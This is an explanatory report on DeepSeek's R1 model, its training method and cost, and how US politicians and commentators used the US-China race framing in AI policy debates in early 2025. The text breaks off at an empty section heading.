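# DeepSeek and the Race Framing in 2025 US AI Policy

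## What DeepSeek released, and where US AI policy stood that week

DeepSeek is a private artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, China. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces text). R1 came close to leading American systems on mathematics and programming problems, and anyone could download it for free. A week later, US technology shares fell sharply. Many people in Washington then began to cite DeepSeek as proof that the United States was in a close race with China and that regulating AI would risk losing it. The race framing is the habit of describing AI development as a contest between the two countries that one side will win, and of judging policies by whether they help win it.

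Much of the argument rested on the factual claims that DeepSeek had built R1 very cheaply and that China had nearly caught up. Catching up means closing the capability gap, the difference between what the best US and Chinese models can do at a given date. Analysts often express that gap as a lag, the time since a US model first reached the Chinese model's current level. These comparisons use frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time. Whether DeepSeek changed US policy is a separate question that depends partly on timing, because the Trump administration began dismantling its predecessor's AI policy the day R1 came out.

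### The company

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project to High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to make trading decisions. He had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. He hired mostly new graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. His stated goal was artificial general intelligence, a machine that can understand or learn the tasks a human can.

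Observers disagreed about how closely DeepSeek was tied to the Chinese state. Yasir Atalan, writing in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, noted that three other Chinese labs had announced strong models at about the same time and thought the government had probably orchestrated the releases. Atalan gave no evidence for this beyond the timing. Mok considered state planning unlikely, and Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, called DeepSeek an outlier without strong government ties. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on January 20, the day of the release, so senior officials knew who he was by then, but the meeting doesn't show that they directed his work.

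### V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose chat model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the full training run used 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that later became famous.

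Compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, is commonly measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

V3 normally answers without much preliminary work. A reasoning model first writes out many intermediate steps, trying approaches and checking them. OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024 but had not published the details of its training. DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes the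 rewarded behavior more likely. DeepSeek chose problems with checkable answers and graded only the results, not the reasoning. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known solution, and in programming, it ran the model's code against test cases.

For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and the algorithm scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

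Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (This ignores a further reward for putting the answer in the required format.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem because every attempt gets the same score. The older standard method needs a second large model to estimate how well each attempt should go. Comparing attempts within a group removes the need for that model.

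During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its written reasoning grew longer, and the model suddenly used the word "wait" more often when going back over earlier steps. R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly.

To make R1, the researchers added more conventional stages. They first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for sticking to one language. Next they trained it on a selection of its own best answers mixed with other material, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by other models. These additions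 barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers in ordinary use, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. R1-Zero therefore already had most of the mathematical skill, and the later stages mostly improved usability. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable checker, which nobody has for tasks such as writing.

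DeepSeek then used R1 to teach smaller models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The company released six distilled models alongside R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes distilling from an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so some version of R1 existed inside the company before V3 came out. The few weeks between the two releases are therefore a poor guide to how long R1 took to build. In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues added that V3's training data included web pages with a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. They said they had collected this text in ordinary web crawling and had not added it on purpose. If so, V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly rather than through deliberate distillation.

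R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights. DeepSeek (2025) released it under the permissive MIT License and explicitly allowed others to use its outputs to train other models (distillation) and to sell what they made. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer their leading models only through services that they control and can switch off.

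People who didn't want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek to run it for them. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. That made R1 about 27 times cheaper to use. But a company can set its prices as low as it likes, so the comparison is weak evidence of what either model cost to train.

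### What Biden's order had required

The main federal policy on AI in January 2025 was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. Because a president cannot create new law by executive order, the White House based the one part that bound private developers on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War.

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. These companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners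 of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department defined better criteria, the model reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Section 4.2 required companies to report, but it set no safety standard for models and required no license. A company had to disclose poor test results, but the section did not prevent it from releasing the model.

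The order's threshold for reporting a model was also high. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning added little. R1-Zero's training involved some 5.3 million attempts; even if every one had run to the maximum permitted length, they would total about 0.2 trillion tokens, against the 14.8 trillion in V3's initial training. An American company that built R1 the way DeepSeek did would have stayed far below the threshold, so it is hard to see how the order could have prevented one from doing so. The order's critics had a stronger case when they objected to what might follow it. The Trump White House later wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

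The rest of the order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in high-risk settings and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. A new AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked on voluntary standards for companies, according to Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*.

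There was little other regulation of AI. Laws against fraud and discrimination applied to it, and export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries, but the United States had "no broad rules on AI" (Fortune, 2024), and only Congress could make them. By January 2025, agencies had finished most of the work that Biden had ordered. According to *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), the major piece still in force was the developers' duty to report.

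### The race framing before DeepSeek

American politicians and investors were already talking about an AI race with China before R1. On a podcast in the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said he supported Donald Trump partly because he feared Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while "China lights up on this", Fortune reported. This was half a year before R1, and others made the same argument in 2025 by pointing to DeepSeek. Trump had also said in a podcast interview that the country needed more energy for AI to compete with China.

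Democrats used similar language but did not draw the same conclusion about regulation. In her 2024 convention speech, quoted by GZERO Media, Kamala Harris promised to lead the world on space and AI and to ensure "that America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". Her party's platform that summer called for new rules on technology. Politicians could believe in a race with China and hold either view of regulation, and the candidates' dispute over Biden's order was partly about things other than the race.

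### From the campaign pledge to the market fall

In December 2023, more than a year before he returned to office, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). Republicans then wrote the repeal into their party platform, published on July 8, 2024 (Leighton, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*, 2024). They objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That same month, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), Trump's allies were drafting a replacement that included an immediate review of "burdensome regulations" and a section headed "Make America First in AI".

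On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump kept the promise hours after his inauguration. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. In it, Trump gave reasons concerning diversity programs, the border, climate policy and overregulation in general, and mentioned neither China nor competition in AI.

On January 21 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure, and remarked that such a venture would normally have gone to China. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. It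 also gave the president's advisers 180 days, until July 22, to write an AI Action Plan.

People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, and the administration encouraged the confusion. The fact sheet it issued that day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation among the new order's effects. Trump's March 17 letter to Congress, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), correctly attributes it to the January 20 order. The fact sheet is more useful for understanding the motive, since it presents the repeal as a promise kept. Like the order, it refers repeatedly to American "leadership" and "dominance" but never mentions China or DeepSeek.

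According to Goodrich, R1 took nearly a week to get wide attention in the Western media. On Monday, January 27, investors sold technology stocks, fearing that efficient models would need fewer expensive chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day, a fall of about 17 percent, and regained part of it on Tuesday.

Washington had therefore taken its first deregulatory steps before the alarm about DeepSeek began. The revocation came seven days before the market fall, and Executive Order 14179 came four days before it. DeepSeek almost certainly did not prompt the revocation, because the pledge to revoke was older than both V3 and R1. Its influence on Executive Order 14179 is slightly harder to rule out, because R1 had been public for three days when Trump signed the order, and someone in the White House may well have heard of it. But the plan to replace Biden's policy also dated from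 the campaign, and Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told O'Brien and Parvini at the time that the new instruction "shouldn't come as a surprise".

Gastfriend also called the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy. On January 27, officials still had to write the Action Plan and decide how strictly to control chip exports. Lawyers already expected the states to step in where the federal government had withdrawn, which would raise the question of whether federal law should override state law, known as preemption.

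## The first three weeks of reaction in Washington

On Monday, January 27, 2025, President Trump, his AI adviser, the Speaker of the House and the leader of the Senate Democrats made public statements about Chinese AI. DeepSeek's R1 had been available for a week, but that day's stock market made it urgent news.

### The market fall

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, lost $589 billion in market value that Monday, the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's, from a 9 percent fall the September before, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Reuters put the January loss at $593 billion in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, and US stocks as a whole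 lost over $1 trillion. By then DeepSeek's free chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts gave two reasons for the panic. Investors had learned that a competitive model might need less compute, and that American AI companies might face stronger Chinese competition, than they had assumed. These two fears should hurt different companies. Nvidia does well whoever builds the best model, so long as the builders need a lot of its chips, although export controls complicate this a little because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China. Its record loss is therefore mainly evidence of the fear about compute.

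Robert Trager of Oxford University thought investors also worried that a "fast follower" could get most of the benefit for much less money than the leaders spend, which would make paying to be first a bad investment. He told Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, that nobody really knew yet whether this was true.

Many people in Washington treated the market's fall as news about China. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, opened the first essay in its series *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment* with the trillion-dollar loss. The essay said the market consequences were still under debate but the policy consequences were clearer: China was a formidable challenger, and the United States would have to adjust its policies.

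### What the politicians said

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. By Monday a senator was repeating the phrase in Congress, and by Thursday the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that works on national security, had used it as the title of a policy brief, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025).

Trump spoke early that evening to House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami. He discussed DeepSeek briefly, late in a long speech about immigration, tariffs and taxes. The full text is in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). He said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI, and added, "I view that as a positive, as an asset." He said American companies would use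 the method too and get the same result for less money, but that nobody really knew whether the claims were true. News reports mostly quoted another line, that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win".

Trump addressed the wake-up call to companies, and the only policy he attached to it was a promise to "unleash" them. Just before the DeepSeek passage, he had mentioned revoking Biden's AI rules, but he did not present that as an answer to China. His stated reason was that he wanted companies to focus on "being the best, not just being the most woken".

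In the same speech, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on foreign chips to force manufacturers to build factories in the United States. Trager told Meyer that the tariffs were in "clear tension" with the push for more AI, because American data centers relied on chips from Taiwan, which would become much more expensive. Trump was talking about winning the race while proposing a policy likely to slow the United States down, at least for a while.

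Trump continued to view DeepSeek favorably. When a reporter asked whether it was a threat to national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development, not a bad development", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group sympathetic to this view. Other Republicans sounded more worried. On the first day, Axios contrasted Speaker Mike Johnson with the president in its headline, *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called R1 a wake-up call "that we've got to step up our game".

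David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his "AI and crypto czar", explicitly connected DeepSeek to the repeal. He estimated that China was three to six months behind the US. R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive", he wrote on X, and Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", adding in brackets, "Obviously not." Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* presented the post as support for the president.

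The bracketed remark was wrong. As Meyer noted the next day, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Sacks also gave no example of anything the order had stopped an American company from doing, and an American company training a model of R1's size would not even have had to report the training. His post could not settle the broader question of whether regulation in general erodes the US lead. Trump had also revoked the order a week earlier, so DeepSeek could only justify revoking it after the fact.

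Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, used the same event to urge Congress to do more. "If Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind," he said on Monday, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a longer speech, apparently the next day, he said DeepSeek had made it "all but official" that China was catching up. He said falling behind on AI would mean falling behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere", and that the worst outcome would be China reaching artificial general intelligence first. He offered to work with Republicans to pass legislation and "make the investments necessary for the U.S. to win", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*.

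Schumer got the chronology wrong. On Monday he spoke of "today's announcement from China", but R1, the model people were comparing to Sputnik, had come out on January 20. In the longer speech he said DeepSeek's chatbot had topped Apple's chart "within hours" of the announcement, though it had taken about a week. He seems to have thought the model was released on the day the market fell.

### Six lessons from one model

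a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm, published the fullest argument for deregulation. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, started from the difference between rockets and software. Rockets need scarce materials and take a long time to rebuild after a failure, while a small team can write software that spreads across the world at once. Rampell thought it therefore made little sense for a government to try to contain AI. The Biden administration had worried that China would copy American open models, and now a Chinese company had released an open model that American companies were rushing to copy.

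Rampell also answered the investors who were selling Nvidia, with an argument economists call the Jevons paradox. When James Watt made the steam engine more efficient, people found so many new uses for the cheaper engines that they burned more coal. If AI follows the same pattern, cheap models will lead to many new applications. Rampell expected American start-ups to build them if the government kept "low regulatory burdens". His firm invests in start-ups, which benefit from having free models to build on.

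Rampell wrote, inaccurately, that Biden's order sought to keep compute below an arbitrary threshold and ban open source. Crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement, and the order asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of open models.

Sacks and Rampell also argued for deregulation from opposite premises about China. Sacks argued that America should not regulate because China obviously would not. Rampell argued that China had stifled its own entrepreneurs, citing a fall in new Chinese start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and that America should keep its advantage by regulating less. Deregulation may still be right, but facts about DeepSeek or China had little to do with how they arrived at it.

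Support for open models did not have to come with deregulation. Itamar Friedman, who runs an Israeli AI coding company, told Meyer that open models could produce results as good as the closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the administration should invest in smaller companies and universities. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made a foreign-policy case for open models in Froman (2025), *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments by the council's experts. She argued that most countries want useful AI soon and cheaply, and that existing chips and open models could give them much of it. By restricting Chinese developers' access to chips, she said, the United States risked making China the leader in the low-cost systems those countries would choose.

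Others expected the government to spend more. The financial analyst Ed Mills predicted more federal investment in AI infrastructure and research, and the Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell thought technology billionaires would persuade Trump that the matter was existential and that "the scale of investment will get ever and ever bigger". This conclusion is odd, since the main attraction of DeepSeek's model was its apparently low cost. Friedman answered that efficiency gains eventually run out, after which anyone who wants more from AI will need scale again.

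Commentators disagreed most about what DeepSeek meant for chip export controls. Alexandr Wang, the head of the American AI company Scale AI, wrote on the weekend before the market fall that DeepSeek was a wake-up call "but it doesn't change the strategy". He said the United States should "race faster" and tighten its chip controls. FDD agreed and urged the new administration to finalize a Biden-era plan to cap exports of advanced chips to many countries, so that China could not obtain them through third parties. It also called for more domestic energy production and a stronger electricity grid to support AI. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called export controls crucial to keeping the United States and its allies in the lead.

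Rush Doshi, another expert in Froman's collection, sorted the people arguing about chips into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers believed that DeepSeek had used more advanced chips than it admitted, and that the controls had worked and would matter more as AI needed more computing. The hypers believed that DeepSeek had got around the controls by ingenuity, by obtaining restricted chips, or both, and that the controls were therefore a mistake. Doshi thought it premature to weaken the controls and suspected that the full facts might favor strengthening them. Both camps could explain R1's existence, so it was weak evidence for either. Deciding between them required knowing which chips DeepSeek had and how it got them.

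A few members of Congress wanted to go further and cut Chinese AI out of the American market. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China, which the Internet Governance Project criticized as a threat to open-source software. FDD pointed out that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that the company collected a lot of data about its users, including their keystrokes. Rampell raised a related fear, that an adversary in control of widely used AI could subtly distort what people believe. Although this fear could also support a ban, he used it to argue that America should build better open models of its own.

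Very few people concluded that the United States and China should cooperate. New America's *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, an essay published before the Paris summit, expressed hope that governments there would turn from national competition toward governing AI together and give poorer countries a larger voice. It described DeepSeek as a reminder that important advances can come from unexpected places.

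R1 was bad news for people worried about catastrophic risk from AI, for reasons that have little to do with who wins the race. If a fairly small company can build a strong reasoning model and publish its weights, then rules aimed at a few large American laboratories will miss some of the danger, and nobody can recall the model if it proves harmful. A closer race would also leave each side less time for testing. On this view, DeepSeek strengthens the case for agreements between countries. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) noted that critics warned, around the time of the Paris summit, that AI could bring about the downfall of human progress as well as secure it. Trump, Sacks and Schumer did not discuss that possibility in their January statements on DeepSeek. Schumer mentioned artificial general intelligence, but the danger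 he saw was that China would get it first.

Many of these people were also repeating views they already held. In 2024, Andreessen had cited competition with China as a reason to oppose regulation. Schumer said the news was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, and Wang said it had not changed his strategy. The R Street essay supported its case with a Chinese government plan from 2017 and an American commission's report from 2021. DeepSeek gave all of them a new example, and they could choose whether to emphasize the low price, the open weights, the chips or the company's Chinese origin.

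### Whether it was a Sputnik moment

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The satellite did little except send out radio beeps, but a modified version of the R-7, the intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union had first flown successfully that August, carried it into orbit. The launch was therefore also a sign that Soviet rockets might soon carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, about four months later.

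The Soviet Union was a few months ahead of the United States in satellites when it launched Sputnik, but DeepSeek was some months behind in reasoning models, since R1 came close to OpenAI's earlier o1 without clearly passing it. R1's low price and the claim that it had cost so little to train surprised people. Anyone could download R1 and test its abilities, much as anyone with a suitable radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, but outsiders could not check DeepSeek's accounts to verify the training cost.

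For these and other reasons, Roberts found few meaningful parallels with 1957. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips, which it bought before the United States restricted them in October 2023, so the controls had not had time to take full effect. DeepSeek's founder called access to chips the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could study the rest because the models were open, then apply them with far more compute. Roberts concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term "if the scaling paradigm holds", meaning if models keep improving mainly by getting larger and using more data and compute.

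Roberts described two ways in which China might still produce a real Sputnik moment. Chinese companies might do better at putting cheap AI to work in factories, cities and ordinary businesses. The United States would then realize only slowly, without the sudden shock of 1957, that it had chosen the wrong path. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain, while American companies were still spending everything on scale.

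Michael Horowitz, also in Froman's collection, agreed that American companies were still ahead but noted that DeepSeek had been able to build on existing models, both open ones and the outputs of closed ones such as OpenAI's. If followers can do that, being first may not be worth much in this generation of AI, and the United States could keep its technical lead without getting a lasting advantage from it. The Sputnik comparison misses this possibility because the Soviet Union did not build Sputnik by learning from American satellites.

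The Sputnik comparison works better as a description of politics. Americans in the late 1950s concluded far more from Sputnik than the launch had shown, and politicians warned for years of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist. Sputnik also led to large public programs, including the creation of NASA in 1958. Schumer's use of the analogy fit this history, since he wanted public investment. Rampell called the analogy "a bit imprecise" but began his essay with the same history, including the government's "expensive crash program". He then recommended light regulation and private enterprise.

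### How officials and internet users read DeepSeek

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied the range of these reactions in both countries by comparing what four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1: the US government, Chinese state media (particularly Xinhuanet), Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at how each group connected physical things, such as chips, data centers or files of model weights, with political stories about national sovereignty, the scale of AI or its openness. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes the results for a general audience.

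The four groups interpreted the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek differently. US officials saw restricting the chips as a way to limit Chinese AI, but thought the restrictions were being evaded. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet treated the chips as proof that the American blockade had failed, and wrote in one article that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold Chinese AI back. On Zhihu, engineers who were pleased with DeepSeek's success pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

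Liu and Widder think the talk and the hardware reinforce each other, in a cycle they call "discursive-material articulation". The chip controls are their clearest example. The United States restricted exports, so Nvidia made a less powerful chip, the H800, that it could still sell in China. DeepSeek did well with the H800, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls. Similarly, R1 suggested that a company might need less compute than people had thought, yet US officials responded by calling for more energy and faster data center construction.

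They conclude from this that "who is winning?" is the wrong question and that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Their comparison shows well that officials fitted DeepSeek into policies they already favored, and the engineers' posts on Zhihu usefully balance the triumphant tone of Chinese state media. But their labels describe the dominant theme in each set of texts, and people who post about AI on Reddit or Zhihu are not typical of either country. Disagreement about what an event means also does not show that there was nothing to measure. One can test how far a Chinese model is behind an American one without deciding whether the two countries are in a race.

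### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance made the administration's most important statement on AI in these weeks on February 11, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of heads of government and technology executives. Earlier summits in the series had focused on safety. Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

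Vance made four main points. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the United States as their partner. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship. Finally, the administration would ensure that AI created jobs, and he said it would never replace human beings. He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that the coming AI Action Plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

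Vance used European examples to explain what was wrong with regulation. He said that strict rules favor large established companies over start-ups, that the European Union's privacy law burdens small firms with endless legal costs, and that some firms had blocked European users to avoid it. In this part of the speech he mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek. He also described the United States as the leader in AI, with every component it needed, whereas Schumer had warned that China was catching up.

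Vance criticized China later in the speech without naming it. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and he promised to block such efforts, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* reasonably took this as an attack on Beijing. He also warned other countries that partnering with such regimes never benefits them. His complaint about China concerned surveillance, propaganda and stolen technology, and he kept it separate from his case against regulation.

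More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit calling for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The US decision not to sign disappointed those who had hoped DeepSeek would push governments toward cooperation. By contrast, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

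Two weeks after the market fall, the vice president set out the administration's full case against regulating AI without relying on DeepSeek. This is only modest evidence about his motives, since a speaker in Paris has good reason to talk about Europe.

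## The six-million-dollar training cost

Of the claims about DeepSeek, the one about its cost unsettled investors most in January 2025. Its model rivaled ChatGPT yet appeared "to have been developed for a fraction of the cost", as Froman put it that week, though he noted that some people thought the company had spent more than it admitted. The claim is much stronger under some comparisons than others. Some set DeepSeek's figure against the cost of a single American training run, some set it against an American company's whole budget, and others compared what users paid.

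### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

The $5.576 million is the cost of the chip time DeepSeek used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the hours into three stages: initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens, further training to handle longer texts, and final tuning.

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 chip-hours

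DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which processed each trillion tokens in 3.7 days and finished the initial training in under two months. The chips were in DeepSeek's own cluster, so the result is an estimate of what the chip time was worth, not a sum that anyone paid. The $2 rate is reasonable, since the research organization Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 an hour for the similar H100 when it estimates other companies' costs. That range would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

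DeepSeek said the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", meaning earlier design work and trial runs in which researchers change one component to see what it contributes. The rental method also leaves out salaries, gathering and cleaning the training text, abandoned models, and the purchase of the chips. It seems to leave out the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning, too. The 5,000 hours of final tuning could hardly have covered that.

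Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found the narrow figure, if anything, high, although some people had suspected that even this figure was too low to be true. A run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations over the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported means that the chips did only about 23 percent of the arithmetic they were capable of, which is unimpressive. This is likely because the mixture-of-experts design forces chips to spend a lot of time passing data to each other. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately used general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number.

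These checks fall short of an audit because outsiders can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek trained V3 on, though anyone can download the model and confirm its size. The reported token count is at least not unusual, since a common rule of thumb gives about 13.4 trillion tokens for a model this large.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The training took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. The experimental R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, R1 itself for $82,000, and the preparation of training examples for $10,000. The total excludes the researchers' earlier experiments with the method on a smaller model, which used older chips.

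The sum was lower than outsiders had guessed. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January, and its largest uncertainty was the number of practice attempts. The chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had argued in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would reveal how many chips it really had. The published number does not show how many chips DeepSeek had, although it covers only the successful runs.

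The new figure soon caused a new misunderstanding. The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* left out the cost of V3, the base model it was built on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for the base model. By DeepSeek's own accounting, the two costs total $5.87 million.

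### What DeepSeek spent altogether

Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on the chips alone.

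These numbers are uncertain. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same analysis, puts the server cost at $1.3 billion. DeepSeek also shared the machines with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, but his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* takes the number of chips from the same analysts, so his figure is not independent confirmation. Goodrich mentioned third-party estimates nearer $100 million, which included engineering and other accumulated costs.

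The estimates and the $5.6 million measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. At Amodei's implied price of $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost roughly $41 million to buy. But the training took less than two months, and DeepSeek could then use the chips for other work. A company copying DeepSeek's success from scratch would have to pay for chips and staff, while one that already had both, along with DeepSeek's published methods, could do it for far less.

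### Runs and budgets

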